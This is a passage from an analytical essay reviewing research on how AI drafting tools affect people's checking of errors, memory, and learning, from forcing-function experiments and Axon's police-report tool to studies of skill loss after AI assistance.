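The students judged suggestions one at a time, but a drafting tool usually produces a whole text. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people an AI-generated plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting. Three of the five plans had one planted fault, such as a missing essential step, and the fault carried over into the draft. Participants judged whether the output was ready to use, answered a forcing prompt if their group had one, judged the output again and wrote feedback on it.

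The assumptions prompt asked people to pick a step in the plan and work out what the AI had assumed, either by choosing from a list or writing their own answer. The what-if prompt asked them to identify the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. One group answered both prompts and a control group answered neither. The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone accepted a faulty plan or draft in their feedback.

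Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.008). But the assumptions group did not differ significantly from the control group, which had no prompt. The two prompts may have differed because the what-if prompt made people worse at spotting faults, not because the assumptions prompt helped.

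A second analysis, which adjusted for the tasks and for differences between people, contradicts the paper's main conclusion. It estimates that people judged the output correctly 33 per cent of the time with the assumptions prompt, 52 per cent with no prompt and 58 per cent with the what-if prompt. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two analyses as consistent. The second analysis may have counted wrong judgements as right ones, which would also explain why it shows people doing better on the tasks with planted faults when the simple counts show them doing worse. If so, correcting the error would make the adjusted figures favour the assumptions prompt.

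Dropout may also have made the assumptions prompt look better than it is. The researchers assigned people to the four conditions in rotation, yet 60 finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If more people gave up when they faced the assumptions prompt, those who stayed may have been more patient than average.

In their abstract, Ghosh and colleagues write that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load". Their tests do not establish a reduction, which would require a reliable difference from the control group. They also write there that users found the what-if prompt more helpful, but in the main experiment, helpfulness ratings for the two separate prompts did not differ significantly. People rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone.

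Interviews with 12 other people give a better reason to think such prompts could be useful. Participants often went back to the source material while answering, even if they had barely looked at it before. A question about what slide six assumes could lead the manager with the ten-slide deck to discover that the 12 per cent fall happened in only one office. However, the questions in the experiment came from a language model that worked through the plan step by step. If a tool failed to detect the limits of the overtime result, its questions might not cover them.

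### Marking passages that may be wrong

A tool can also direct users' attention to particular passages. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024) reported an early field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture. The participants were 140 of the firm's research professionals, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* by Arnab Chakraborty (2024), Accenture's chief responsible AI officer. They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles and could use as much or as little of the supplied ChatGPT text as they wished.

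One group saw plain text. Another saw possible errors in orange and, below the text, a blue list of information from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. A third group saw all of this plus purple highlights on text that matched the prompt, company databases or public sources.

| Result | No highlights | Errors and omissions | All three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
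| Extra time, first summary | baseline | not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | baseline | not significant | 61% |

People without highlights missed more errors than those with them, by 31 per cent in the first summary and 10 per cent in the second. Marking the text that was probably correct seems to have added work without helping people find more omissions. Even the best group overlooked nearly half of the omissions, although the screen listed them. Their final summaries were still 60 to 80 per cent similar to the ChatGPT text.

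The study was more a test of good highlighting than of a working product. The researchers produced the marks with a mixture of software and human judgement, and told participants the tool was hypothetical. They also planted some errors without highlighting them, but the article doesn't give separate results for these. This gap matters because someone who sees a few orange passages may assume the rest is correct.

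Highlighting made almost no difference to whether people said they were more aware of the errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes Gosline, the MIT researcher on the project, as saying that this suggests overconfidence. It could equally mean that people relied on the highlights to find errors and learned little about where errors occur. In that case, the benefit would disappear when they went back to a tool without highlights.

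It is hard for a tool to choose what to highlight without human help. An obvious signal is the probability that the language model assigned to each word it generated, but a low probability may only mean that several wordings were possible. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of highlighting AI-generated code with 30 programmers. Highlighting the code that the model had been least likely to generate was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the code that a separate model expected programmers to change helped them finish faster and make more targeted edits.

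Prose might be even harder to check than code, because programmers can run their code to see whether it works. The tool could assign a high probability to the 12 per cent figure on slide six because it is copied accurately from the report, but the slide is misleading because it omits the phrase "in one office". A single confidence figure for a whole draft would help even less in finding such a fault. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between showing the AI's confidence and showing the explanation alone, although their participants considered only one recommendation at a time.

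### Blanks and saved drafts in police reports

Some American police forces use Axon's Draft One, an AI drafting tool with built-in forcing functions. Axon, a body-camera manufacturer, designed the tool to generate a report from audio recorded at an incident, which the officer then edits and signs. The company says it instructs the model to leave a marked blank where the report seems to need a detail the model doesn't have, such as a suspect's height. It presents the blanks as a proofreading safeguard and a way to reduce invented details.

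Axon's product card states that officers must fill in the blanks and sign off on a report's accuracy before submitting it. But Axon's launch statement, as Police Magazine reported it, said officers could either add the missing information or remove the placeholder. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also pointed out in 2025 that officers can quickly delete the placeholders.

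Blanks are useful for gaps that the model flags, but much less useful for mistakes that it does not flag. An officer could fill in a suspect's height from memory without rereading a sentence that attributes a threat to the wrong person. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) calls the blanks a "purported" safeguard and warns that unclear audio can add transcription errors to those of the language model.

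Police departments can also turn on a feature that puts obvious errors into the draft, which the officer has to remove before submitting it. An Axon representative describes it in *Reporting Live*, an interview about the product. The feature uses seeded errors, a research method, as a routine check. Finding one shows that the officer has read that part of the report, but an absurd sentence is easy to spot while skimming. Subtler errors would test attention better, but they would be dangerous if the officer missed one and the software failed to stop the report.

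*California SB 524* (full text in AGORA) requires each police agency to have a policy on official reports that officers write wholly or partly with AI. Each such report must disclose that AI was used and name the program, and the officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. The agency must keep a record of who used the AI and of any video or audio used to create the report. According to EFF, Utah also requires a disclaimer and makes officers certify that they checked the report.

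California agencies must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663*, as updated on 1 January 2026, defines a first draft as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence". The law does not require agencies to keep every draft. If an officer discards the first version and generates another, the agency could comply by keeping only the first, even if the final report was based on the second.

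Before the law took effect, Draft One did not store its original drafts, and EFF reported that Axon had designed it that way. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) now has a section on an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", so Axon has at least added a function for handling saved drafts.

A saved draft lets a judge or defence lawyer see later which words came from the tool. EFF, which supported the bill, says this was the rule's purpose. The possibility of later review may make officers more careful, but the rule doesn't force them to check anything. To find out whether an officer missed an error, someone would have to compare the draft and the final report with the recording.

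### Clicking through the checks

The main objection to forcing functions is that people will learn to get past them without thinking. An officer who signs the same statement on every shift may soon sign it as automatically as most people accept a website's terms. The experiments described here were too short to rule this out. Buçinca's participants needed about 15 minutes, Tao's students did one class activity, Ghosh's participants took about an hour, and Accenture's researchers had less than three days.

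Even over these short periods, hints conflict about whether users keep checking carefully. Some of Tao's students were repeating the same reason by the end of eight suggestions. At Accenture, highlighting improved error detection less in the second summary than in the first, though the texts differed and the researchers did not show that the novelty had worn off. In Ghosh's experiment, however, people examined the assumptions behind several steps on average, although the software required only one. They also knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus.

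Research on computer security warnings has followed people for longer. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw warnings about the permissions that mobile apps requested. People heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

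Drafting prompts could lose their effect with repetition, as warnings can, but the comparison isn't exact because a person can dismiss a warning with one tap, whereas writing a reason takes some effort each time. That effort also gives people a motive to take shortcuts, such as pasting in a stock phrase or asking a chatbot to write the reason. Rewording a prompt might keep people reading it, but it wouldn't stop either shortcut.

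Using forcing functions sparingly would at least give people less practice at evading them, and it would also save time. Among Tao's students who did not accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about two minutes when they did not have to give reasons and five minutes when they did, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. Half of the suggestions were flawed, and requiring reasons prevented about one bad acceptance per student, so each one prevented took about three extra minutes. If only one suggestion in 20 were flawed and the requirement still helped as much, preventing one bad acceptance would take about half an hour. That could be worthwhile for a police report or a message about chest pain, but hardly for the wording of a routine email.

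The content of a prompt also matters. If the tool asked the manager to justify slide six, the manager could reasonably answer "the board cares about overtime" without checking anything. If it asked for the report page behind each figure, the manager would have to find the overtime results and would probably see that the fall occurred in one office. None of these experiments tested such a requirement. The requirement also wouldn't help the manager find the missing warning on page 31, because no figure in the deck would lead there. If the tool supplied the page numbers, checking would be quicker, but the manager could again approve the slide without opening the report.

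## Preparation lost when the draft comes first

A manager who checks the deck has to read only the pages of the report that its claims draw on. Building the slides from the report takes longer, but it involves several kinds of work that checking does not.

To write a sentence for slide six, for example, the manager has to decide where overtime fell. Before adding "because of the new system", the manager has to ask what else changed there, and might then find the warning on page 31 about extra staff. Deciding whether the slide goes before or after the recommendation means deciding whether the result supports it. Writing the slide doesn't guarantee this thinking, because a hurried manager might skip it and copy the 12 per cent from the executive summary.

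*Writing Is Not Thinking* (Fourie, 2026) divides scholarly writing into seven tasks. In the first six, the writer puts settled content into grammatical sentences, makes vague ideas explicit enough to inspect, produces alternative versions, revises, decides what the evidence supports, and chooses the order and emphasis. The seventh is practice, which makes the writer better at the other six. An AI drafting tool does most of the first six at once, including some the user may not have meant to hand over.

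### Memory for what people produce

People tend to remember material they produce better than material they read, which psychologists call the generation effect. Slamecka and Graf (1978) demonstrated it in *The Generation Effect* with pairs of words on 100 cards. In their first experiment, half of the 24 students saw one word, the first letter of another and a rule connecting them. Given "rapid", the letter "f" and the rule "synonym", they produced "fast". The other half read the complete pairs. Everyone said both words aloud, then tried to pick out the second word of each pair from a set of three. Students who had produced the words recognized more of them and were more confident in their answers.

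Telling students beforehand that a test was coming made no difference in the next two experiments. The third also checked whether producing a word made people remember everything on the card better. In that recognition test it didn't. Students were better at recognizing the words they had produced, but no better with the cue words they had only read. If the same holds for documents, writing a slide helps the manager remember its claim more than the pages around it. (The advantage did extend beyond the produced words when Slamecka and Graf used a different test, cued recall.)

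Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found that experiments exaggerate the memory advantage of generating words over reading them when the same people do both, perhaps because people pay more attention to the words they generate. Slamecka and Graf still found an advantage when they used separate groups in their first experiment, so the effect is real, but its size depends on the design. Fourie cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which the average advantage was about 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who generates the material does better than about 66 per cent of those who read it. The advantage shrinks as the material becomes more complex.

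A second meta-analysis that Fourie cites is closer to the manager's task. Across 56 school experiments, writing about science, social studies or mathematics improved learning by about 0.30 standard deviations, though results varied widely.

Slamecka and Graf fixed the answers in advance so that both groups would study the same words. This removed the choice of what to write, which people have when they draft a document. The experiments are good evidence that producing text helps people remember it, but they can't show whether it helps people select evidence or find gaps.

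### AI early, late, throughout or never

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) studied how people read sources and build an argument from them. Their 393 participants played city council members responding to a company that had contaminated the water. The company offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, including a map of the contamination, a leaked estimate of cleanup costs, a campaign pamphlet and an irrelevant birthday interview with the company's founder. Each person decided whether to accept the offer and wrote an essay explaining why.

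Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. In an earlier pilot, people without a time limit had averaged 20 minutes. The researchers also randomly assigned access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o and loaded with all seven documents. Some people could use it only in the first third of their time, some only in the last third, some throughout and some never.

The essay score is a count:

Essay score = valid arguments + references to documents + judgements of a source's trustworthiness − fabrications − writing errors − repeated arguments

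An essay with five valid arguments, two references and one repetition would score 6. An argument counted as valid if it appeared on a list that researchers had drawn up from the documents. A language model scored the essays, and one of the researchers scored 100 participants' essays by hand to check that the two sets of scores agreed reasonably well. After writing the essay, participants summarized as many of the documents as they could remember, earning one point for each correct summary and half a point for each partly correct one.

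| Average score | AI early | AI throughout | AI late | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Recall (of 7), 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Recall (of 7), 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

Zhi and colleagues' tests support a weaker conclusion than the reversal that their essay scores seem to show and their abstract describes. With 10 minutes, people who had AI early or throughout scored significantly higher than those who had it late, but the difference between early access (3.80) and no AI (2.75) was not significant. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly.

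There is strong evidence, however, that the effect of timing depended on how long people had (p < 0.001). People who began with AI gained little from the extra 20 minutes. It added 1.2 points for those with AI throughout and 0.7 for those with early access, compared with 3.9 for people with late access and 3.0 for people without AI.

The evidence on recall is also mixed. With 30 minutes, people who had AI throughout remembered significantly less than those who never had it. People with early access also remembered less than those without AI, but the difference was not significant. Recall with late access did not differ reliably from recall with full access or none. With 10 minutes, recall was about equally poor in every group. The best group, with 30 minutes and no AI, scored only 2.99 out of 7, so working without AI did not ensure that people knew the sources.

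The early and late groups had the same amount of time with the chatbot and the same amount without it, so only the order differed. Few people in any group pasted its text, and many used it to summarize or clarify documents. But when given 30 minutes, people who had AI throughout opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without AI. Zhi and colleagues think the chatbot's first answers anchored people, giving them less reason to return to the sources.

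Among people given 30 minutes, those with late access to AI wrote less one-sided essays than those without AI. The researchers measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer. It averaged 3.42 with late access and 4.41 without AI, a significant difference, although both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added points in its favour that the chatbot had also mentioned. One had already finished an essay but, prompted by the chatbot's list of pros and cons, added a passage on the immediate financial relief the offer would bring.

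The chatbot answered questions and did not give everyone a complete draft, so a drafting tool could have a larger or smaller effect. A current model might also supply more of the listed arguments than GPT-4o did. People who started with it would then score higher, even though they would have learned no more about the documents. They might not notice the difference, because participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied with access to AI.

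### Forming ideas before seeing the AI's

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, studied an earlier stage, when a writer is still collecting ideas. They asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, such as that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The others had to save at least three ideas of their own before the software unlocked it.

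| Average | AI from the start | Own ideas first | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.006 |
| Number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 | 0.063 |
| Creative self-efficacy (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 5.3 | 0.018 |
| Credit given to oneself (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 4.3 | 0.029 |
| Credit given to the AI (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.2 | 0.007 |

Creative self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can produce good ideas, fell from 5.1 to 4.6 during the task among people who started with AI and hardly changed in the other group. One person who started with AI described the work as typing a prompt and retyping it if the results were disappointing. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of ideas or in how varied each person's ideas were.

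Part of the difference in similarity comes from the study's design, since people who had to write three ideas before seeing the AI's could not have copied those three from it. The similarity score also rises with the number of AI suggestions a person generates, even if each one is no closer to the person's own ideas, because the score is the length of a vector of similarities, which grows as entries are added. People who had the AI for longer may have asked it for more suggestions.

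Qin and colleagues also told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were true, and did not judge the ideas' quality, so an idea formed without the AI can still be wrong. The results on confidence and credit are more useful for a manager who has to speak for the deck, but a manager who feels like its author still needs to have read the report.

### Essays and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of preparation and AI, and its findings are among the easiest to overstate. It recorded the brain activity of 54 people, mostly students, as they wrote 20-minute essays on questions from an American college admissions test. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine without AI answers, and 18 had no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions. After each essay, they answered questions, including one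 that asked them to quote a sentence from it without looking.

| Quoted a sentence correctly (of 18) | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Second essay | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Third essay | 12 | 16 | 16 |

The first row fits the generation effect. People who used a search engine also had outside help, but they presumably wrote most of their own sentences, and they could quote them about as well as people with no tools. By the second essay, participants knew that the question was coming, and the gap almost disappeared, so ChatGPT users could evidently remember a sentence if they had a reason to. The difference after the third essay could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

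The researchers also used electrodes on the scalp to estimate connectivity, meaning how strongly the signals at different points were related. They report that connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and wrote on topics they had already covered. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without tools, and nine who had written without tools now used ChatGPT. Those who stopped using ChatGPT showed more connectivity than unaided writers had in their first session, but less than those writers reached later. Kosmyna and colleagues treat this as a sign of "cognitive debt", a lasting disadvantage from earlier reliance on AI.

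In a commentary on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants. They also point out that the researchers may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data and did not make clear how they corrected for that many. The order of the three groups is not consistent, because ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity than search users in some frequency bands. Weaker connectivity could also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation, as well as less thought.

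Stanković and colleagues also question whether quoting one sentence measures learning. Participants had to summarize their main arguments as well, which would have been a better test, but the researchers did not report the results. "Your Brain on ChatGPT" contradicts itself about the fourth session. Its results section reports that one of the nine people who had moved to ChatGPT could quote correctly, compared with seven of the nine writing alone, but its abstract says that the people who had moved to ChatGPT had better recall.

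In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna warns against reading the results as evidence of "dumbness in the brain" and says that more connectivity is not necessarily better. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, adds that rewriting an essay on a familiar topic may use different mental resources from writing a new one.

*Prober.ai* (2026), which presents a writing tool designed not to generate text, cites the study as showing that the effect persisted when participants were told to treat ChatGPT as a "thinking partner". However, the study's protocol describes no such instruction.

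### The dispute over writing and thinking

Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University who used AI to help draft the article, disagrees with critics who often argue that writing is thinking, so handing over the writing means handing over the thinking too. Fourie argues that putting a problem into words for the first time helps form a writer's judgement, but turning a settled account into good English usually doesn't. A researcher who takes three hours to write a page that a native speaker could write in one gains little understanding from the extra two hours.

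Fourie also argues that cheap drafting can improve an argument by letting its author test more versions:

Versions tested = hours available ÷ (hours to draft one + hours to check one)

An author with 40 hours who spends seven hours drafting each version and one hour checking it can test five versions. If a tool cuts drafting to one hour, the author can test 20. Even instant drafting would allow only 40, because someone still has to check each version. Testing more versions may improve the finished paper, but Fourie counts the author's future judgement as a second product of writing. Judgement fades without use, and writers renew it by formulating problems themselves, revising, verifying claims and receiving feedback. When a tool supplies the first draft, the writer loses at least the practice of formulating the problem.

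As Fourie recounts it, the economist Deirdre McCloskey defended the opposing view in 1985, arguing that content and expression are inseparable. She thought writers discover the details of an argument only by writing it out, and often find a flaw in its foundations as they do. The philosopher Richard Menary went further in 2007, arguing that written marks can become part of the thinking itself, because people manipulate them to do things they could not do in their heads.

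If McCloskey's objection is right, the arithmetic above may not hold, because the formula assumes that an author can check a version equally well whoever wrote it. An author who would have found a flaw in the seventh hour of drafting may miss it in an hour of checking a generated version, so 20 such versions could be worth less than five written by hand. Fourie concedes that the model doesn't resolve this objection. The assumption is most likely to hold for text such as a description of a settled method. It is least likely to hold for an original argument from uncertain evidence, which Fourie also thinks is the most dangerous kind of writing to delegate.

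Both sides recommend nearly the same practice, which is to write one's own account, get criticism and revise. They differ over how much the writer must put into prose. Judging by slide six, full sentences seem worth some effort when a claim involves a cause. The manager could jot down "overtime −12%" without deciding where it fell or why, but would find it harder to write "the new system cut overtime by 12 per cent in all three offices" without looking at the results. A plain sentence would do, and the tool could polish it afterwards. The experiments by Zhi and colleagues and Qin and colleagues can't settle how much prose is needed, because neither compared people who first wrote prose with people who first made notes or talked the problem through.

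### Working first and using AI second

These findings suggest that users may do better to work out their own account before they see the tool's. Fourie suggests writing down the question, the main claim, the evidence, the causes involved and what remains uncertain, without worrying about style. The user then has something to compare the draft with and has already produced the points they most need to remember. The tool can draft from that account. It can also look for omissions, as it did for the people in the water experiment who had argued only one side.

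A drafting tool could make users prepare first by keeping its generate button locked until they have saved a few points, as the software in *Timing Matters* did. Zhi and colleagues propose gentler versions, such as asking for the user's initial thoughts or responding more slowly. They also suggest asking how much time the user has and helping people in a hurry immediately. Having users write the points themselves seems to be important. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, people who only highlighted passages for the AI to use felt less like authors than people who let it draw on the full articles.

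Working first is most likely to lead to worse work when time is short. If average essay scores in the water experiment changed in a straight line between 10 and 30 minutes, early access would, roughly estimated, stop being an advantage over no AI at about 19 minutes and over late access at about 22. People in the pilot took 20 minutes when they had no limit. A reasonable guess is that working first helps when someone has at least as long as the job would normally take, but the experiment tested just two time limits and several of the differences behind the estimate were not significant.

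By that rule, the manager should begin with the tool, since an hour is too short to read the whole report. A short version of the sequence may still be worthwhile. Before opening the deck, the manager could spend ten minutes on the results pages and write three sentences about what the trial found, with page numbers. If a sentence about overtime named one office, the manager would see that slide six contradicted it. The manager could then ask the tool which warnings in the report the three sentences ignore, and might learn about the warning on page 31. Nobody has tested a version this short, and in the water experiment, people who had ten minutes remembered no more when they worked alone.

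For a routine email that nobody will ask about, preparing first is mostly a waste of time. People writing in a second language lose more if they have to produce good English before getting help, so their first account should be allowed to be rough or in their own language. Working alone can also make people more attached to one side, as the essays written without AI suggest. Forming an independent view first may not protect people from a persuasive draft either. Fourie cites an experiment in which people who reasoned privately before hearing someone else's explanation were only slightly less swayed by it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

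Beginners are another exception. Fourie cites research showing that they often learn more from worked examples than from unguided attempts, while people with some preparation may benefit from struggling first. A new employee who has never seen a board presentation might do better to study a good one, even an AI-generated one, and then build the next from a report without using the tool.

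## What happens to skill after the tool is taken away

People who worry that AI drafting tools make writers worse may mean three different things. The tool may lower the quality of today's work, as it did on slide six. It may reduce what someone learns from a task, as when the manager can't say what happened in the other two offices. Or someone may lose an ability they once had. A manager who has built decks from long reports for ten years might find it slow and difficult to do by hand after two years of using generated decks. Only this kind of loss counts as deskilling. A new employee who always uses the tool may never learn to condense a report, which is also a problem for the employer, but it isn't deskilling because the employee never had the skill.

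Researchers can measure how an AI drafting tool affects people's current work by grading what they produce with and without it. To measure learning, researchers have to take the tool away and test people on their own, preferably after randomly assigning who could use it. To detect deskilling, they have to test people who already have the skill, unaided, before they adopt the tool and again after months of use. They also have to compare these people with similar people who never adopted it, because skills also change with workload and practice. An experiment on learning can take an hour, which helps explain why the evidence on learning is much better than the evidence on deskilling.

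### A gain that lasted a week

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that students learned more on average, not less, when they could use AI to help them write an essay. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write about 500 words on it. Everyone received a short introductory text. About half of the students, chosen at random, could use any AI tool and received a ChatGPT account. The others could search the web and use the library, but not AI.

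All the students then took a five-question test without help. About a week later they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay on the same topic, this time with no AI, notes or internet.

| Outcome | AI forbidden | Effect of allowing AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, same day | 56.3% correct | +6.7 points | 0.034 |
| Test, one week later | 49.5% correct | +5.1 points | 0.027 |
| Essay written with AI available (0 to 10) | 6.19 | +0.25 | 0.245 |
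| Essay written a week later without AI (0 to 10) | 5.08 | +0.31 | 0.143 |

Each test gain equals 0.27 standard deviations, which would put the average student allowed to use AI ahead of about 61 per cent of those who were not. About a third of the students with access never used it, so the gain for those who did was probably larger, at an estimated 10 points on the same day and 7.5 a week later.

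Contractor and Reyes report that about 76 per cent of the gain lasted (5.1 divided by 6.7). Measured in standard deviations, the gain did not shrink, because scores on the longer test were less spread out. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether any of the gain faded.

The evidence that students became better writers is weaker. Graders scored the later essays 0.41 points higher on both style and relevance to the question, but the differences in accuracy, evidence, organization and overall quality could all be due to chance.

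Students with access to AI spent about as long on the task as the others, but they spent less of that time writing (48 per cent, compared with 53) and more of it reading and searching (49 per cent, compared with 44). The water experiment had the opposite result, perhaps because people could use a chatbot to avoid reading seven documents. The students had one short text and could ask the AI for more explanation than the text contained.

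Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for 2.2 points of the 6.7-point same-day gain. About 17 per cent of the students allowed to use AI broke the rules of the first test, compared with 5 per cent of the others.

The weakest students seem to have learned the least from AI, even though it may improve weak writers' drafts more than anyone else's. The test gain was 0.05 standard deviations in the bottom quarter by college grades, and between 0.19 and 0.29 in the other three quarters. These groups are small, so the pattern is only suggestive.

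### Asking for an explanation or for an essay

A language model sorted the students' ChatGPT logs by how they had used it. About half of the users (roughly 35 students) worked with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain concepts. About a third (23 students) had it do the work for them, such as drafting the essay. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

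| Outcome | Asked AI to explain | Asked AI to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Test, same day | +0.44 | +0.33 |
| Test, one week later | +0.29 | +0.19 |
| Essay written with AI available | +0.05 | +0.54 |
| Essay written a week later without AI | +0.22 | +0.02 |

Students who had AI do the work handed in much better essays, but their advantage disappeared when they wrote without it. A teacher who saw only the first essays would have wrongly concluded that the students had improved.

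The students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison isn't randomized. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in the topic, and they spent more time reading and searching. Their gains a week later weren't statistically significant on either the test (p = 0.061) or the essay (p = 0.216). The students who had AI do the work apparently gained nothing as writers, but a week later they did no worse than students who had never had it. To find out whether the type of use matters, researchers would have to give some students a tool that only explains and others a tool that only drafts.

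Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments that tested people without AI after they had learned with it. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than in their own experiment. But this average combines very different uses of AI. In one experiment, high-school students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved more math practice problems but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam. Lessons in which a teacher guided students' use of a chatbot raised scores by 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations.

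The Middlebury students all had the same amount of time and had to stay until the session was nearly over, so they gained little by hurrying. People generally use a drafting tool to finish sooner, which is why Contractor and Reyes say their findings don't imply that widespread use of AI will increase learning. The generated deck may well leave the manager better informed if the time it saves goes to reading the report, but it won't if that time goes to another meeting.

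### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found losses in both persistence and unaided performance within 15 minutes. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants answered questions with a chatbot that already had the solutions to the fraction problems, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more questions. People could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

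| Final three questions | Solved, no AI before | Solved, AI before | Skipped, no AI before | Skipped, AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first row exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with the chatbot who couldn't do fractions could still reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and only six of the 191 with AI, so the remaining people working alone were a stronger group. The second experiment screened people before they saw the chatbot, and the gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6. The difference in how often people skipped problems also shrank enough that it could be chance (p = 0.239). The best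 evidence that people gave up more readily is therefore the reading experiment, which had 168 participants after exclusions.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but again people chose how to use the tool.

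Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, so these results aren't evidence of deskilling. People who worked alone had just practised on about a dozen problems, with the correct answer shown after each mistake, and people who copied answers had missed that practice. Some of those who lost the chatbot may also have resented it and seen no reason to make an effort for the same pay, whereas a manager who has to face a board has a better reason to persist. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. They suggest that quick answers may change how long people expect a task to take, so that working alone starts to feel slow. If so, the effect could build up with daily use, but a single session can't test that.

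### Learning a trade with an assistant

A skill people need for their jobs suffered too. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 software engineers, mostly junior, as they learned Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it, and some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, but the instructions encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

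Engineers with the AI assistant scored 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who wrote the code by hand (p = 0.01). They finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, engineers without AI ran into more errors and probably learned to debug by fixing them.

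The researchers also watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked. Four engineers who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Two others had it generate the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent, almost the same as the people without AI. These groups are far too small to show that asking questions caused the higher scores, though the pattern resembles the one at Middlebury.

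Shen and Tamkin's engineers and the Middlebury students had the same 35 minutes and similar assistants, but their average results went in opposite directions. One possible reason is that the students' tests covered facts and concepts, which a good explanation can teach, while debugging takes practice. Drafting a report involves both. An explanation from the tool could teach the manager what the trial found, but learning to notice when a draft presents one office's figure as the figure for three is more like debugging.

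### Practising on cover letters

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing writing as a skill. They taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to skim. One group practised by rewriting a poor cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly. Another practised alone, and a third didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI.

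People who had practised with AI typed only about a quarter as much during practice as those who had practised alone, but their final letters were better by 0.38 standard deviations. In another test the next day, the advantage was 0.41. In a further experiment with 2,997 people, practising with AI improved later letters slightly more than personal feedback from professional editors did. The tool seems to have helped by supplying a good example, since people who only read a letter that AI had revised improved as much as people who practised with the tool.

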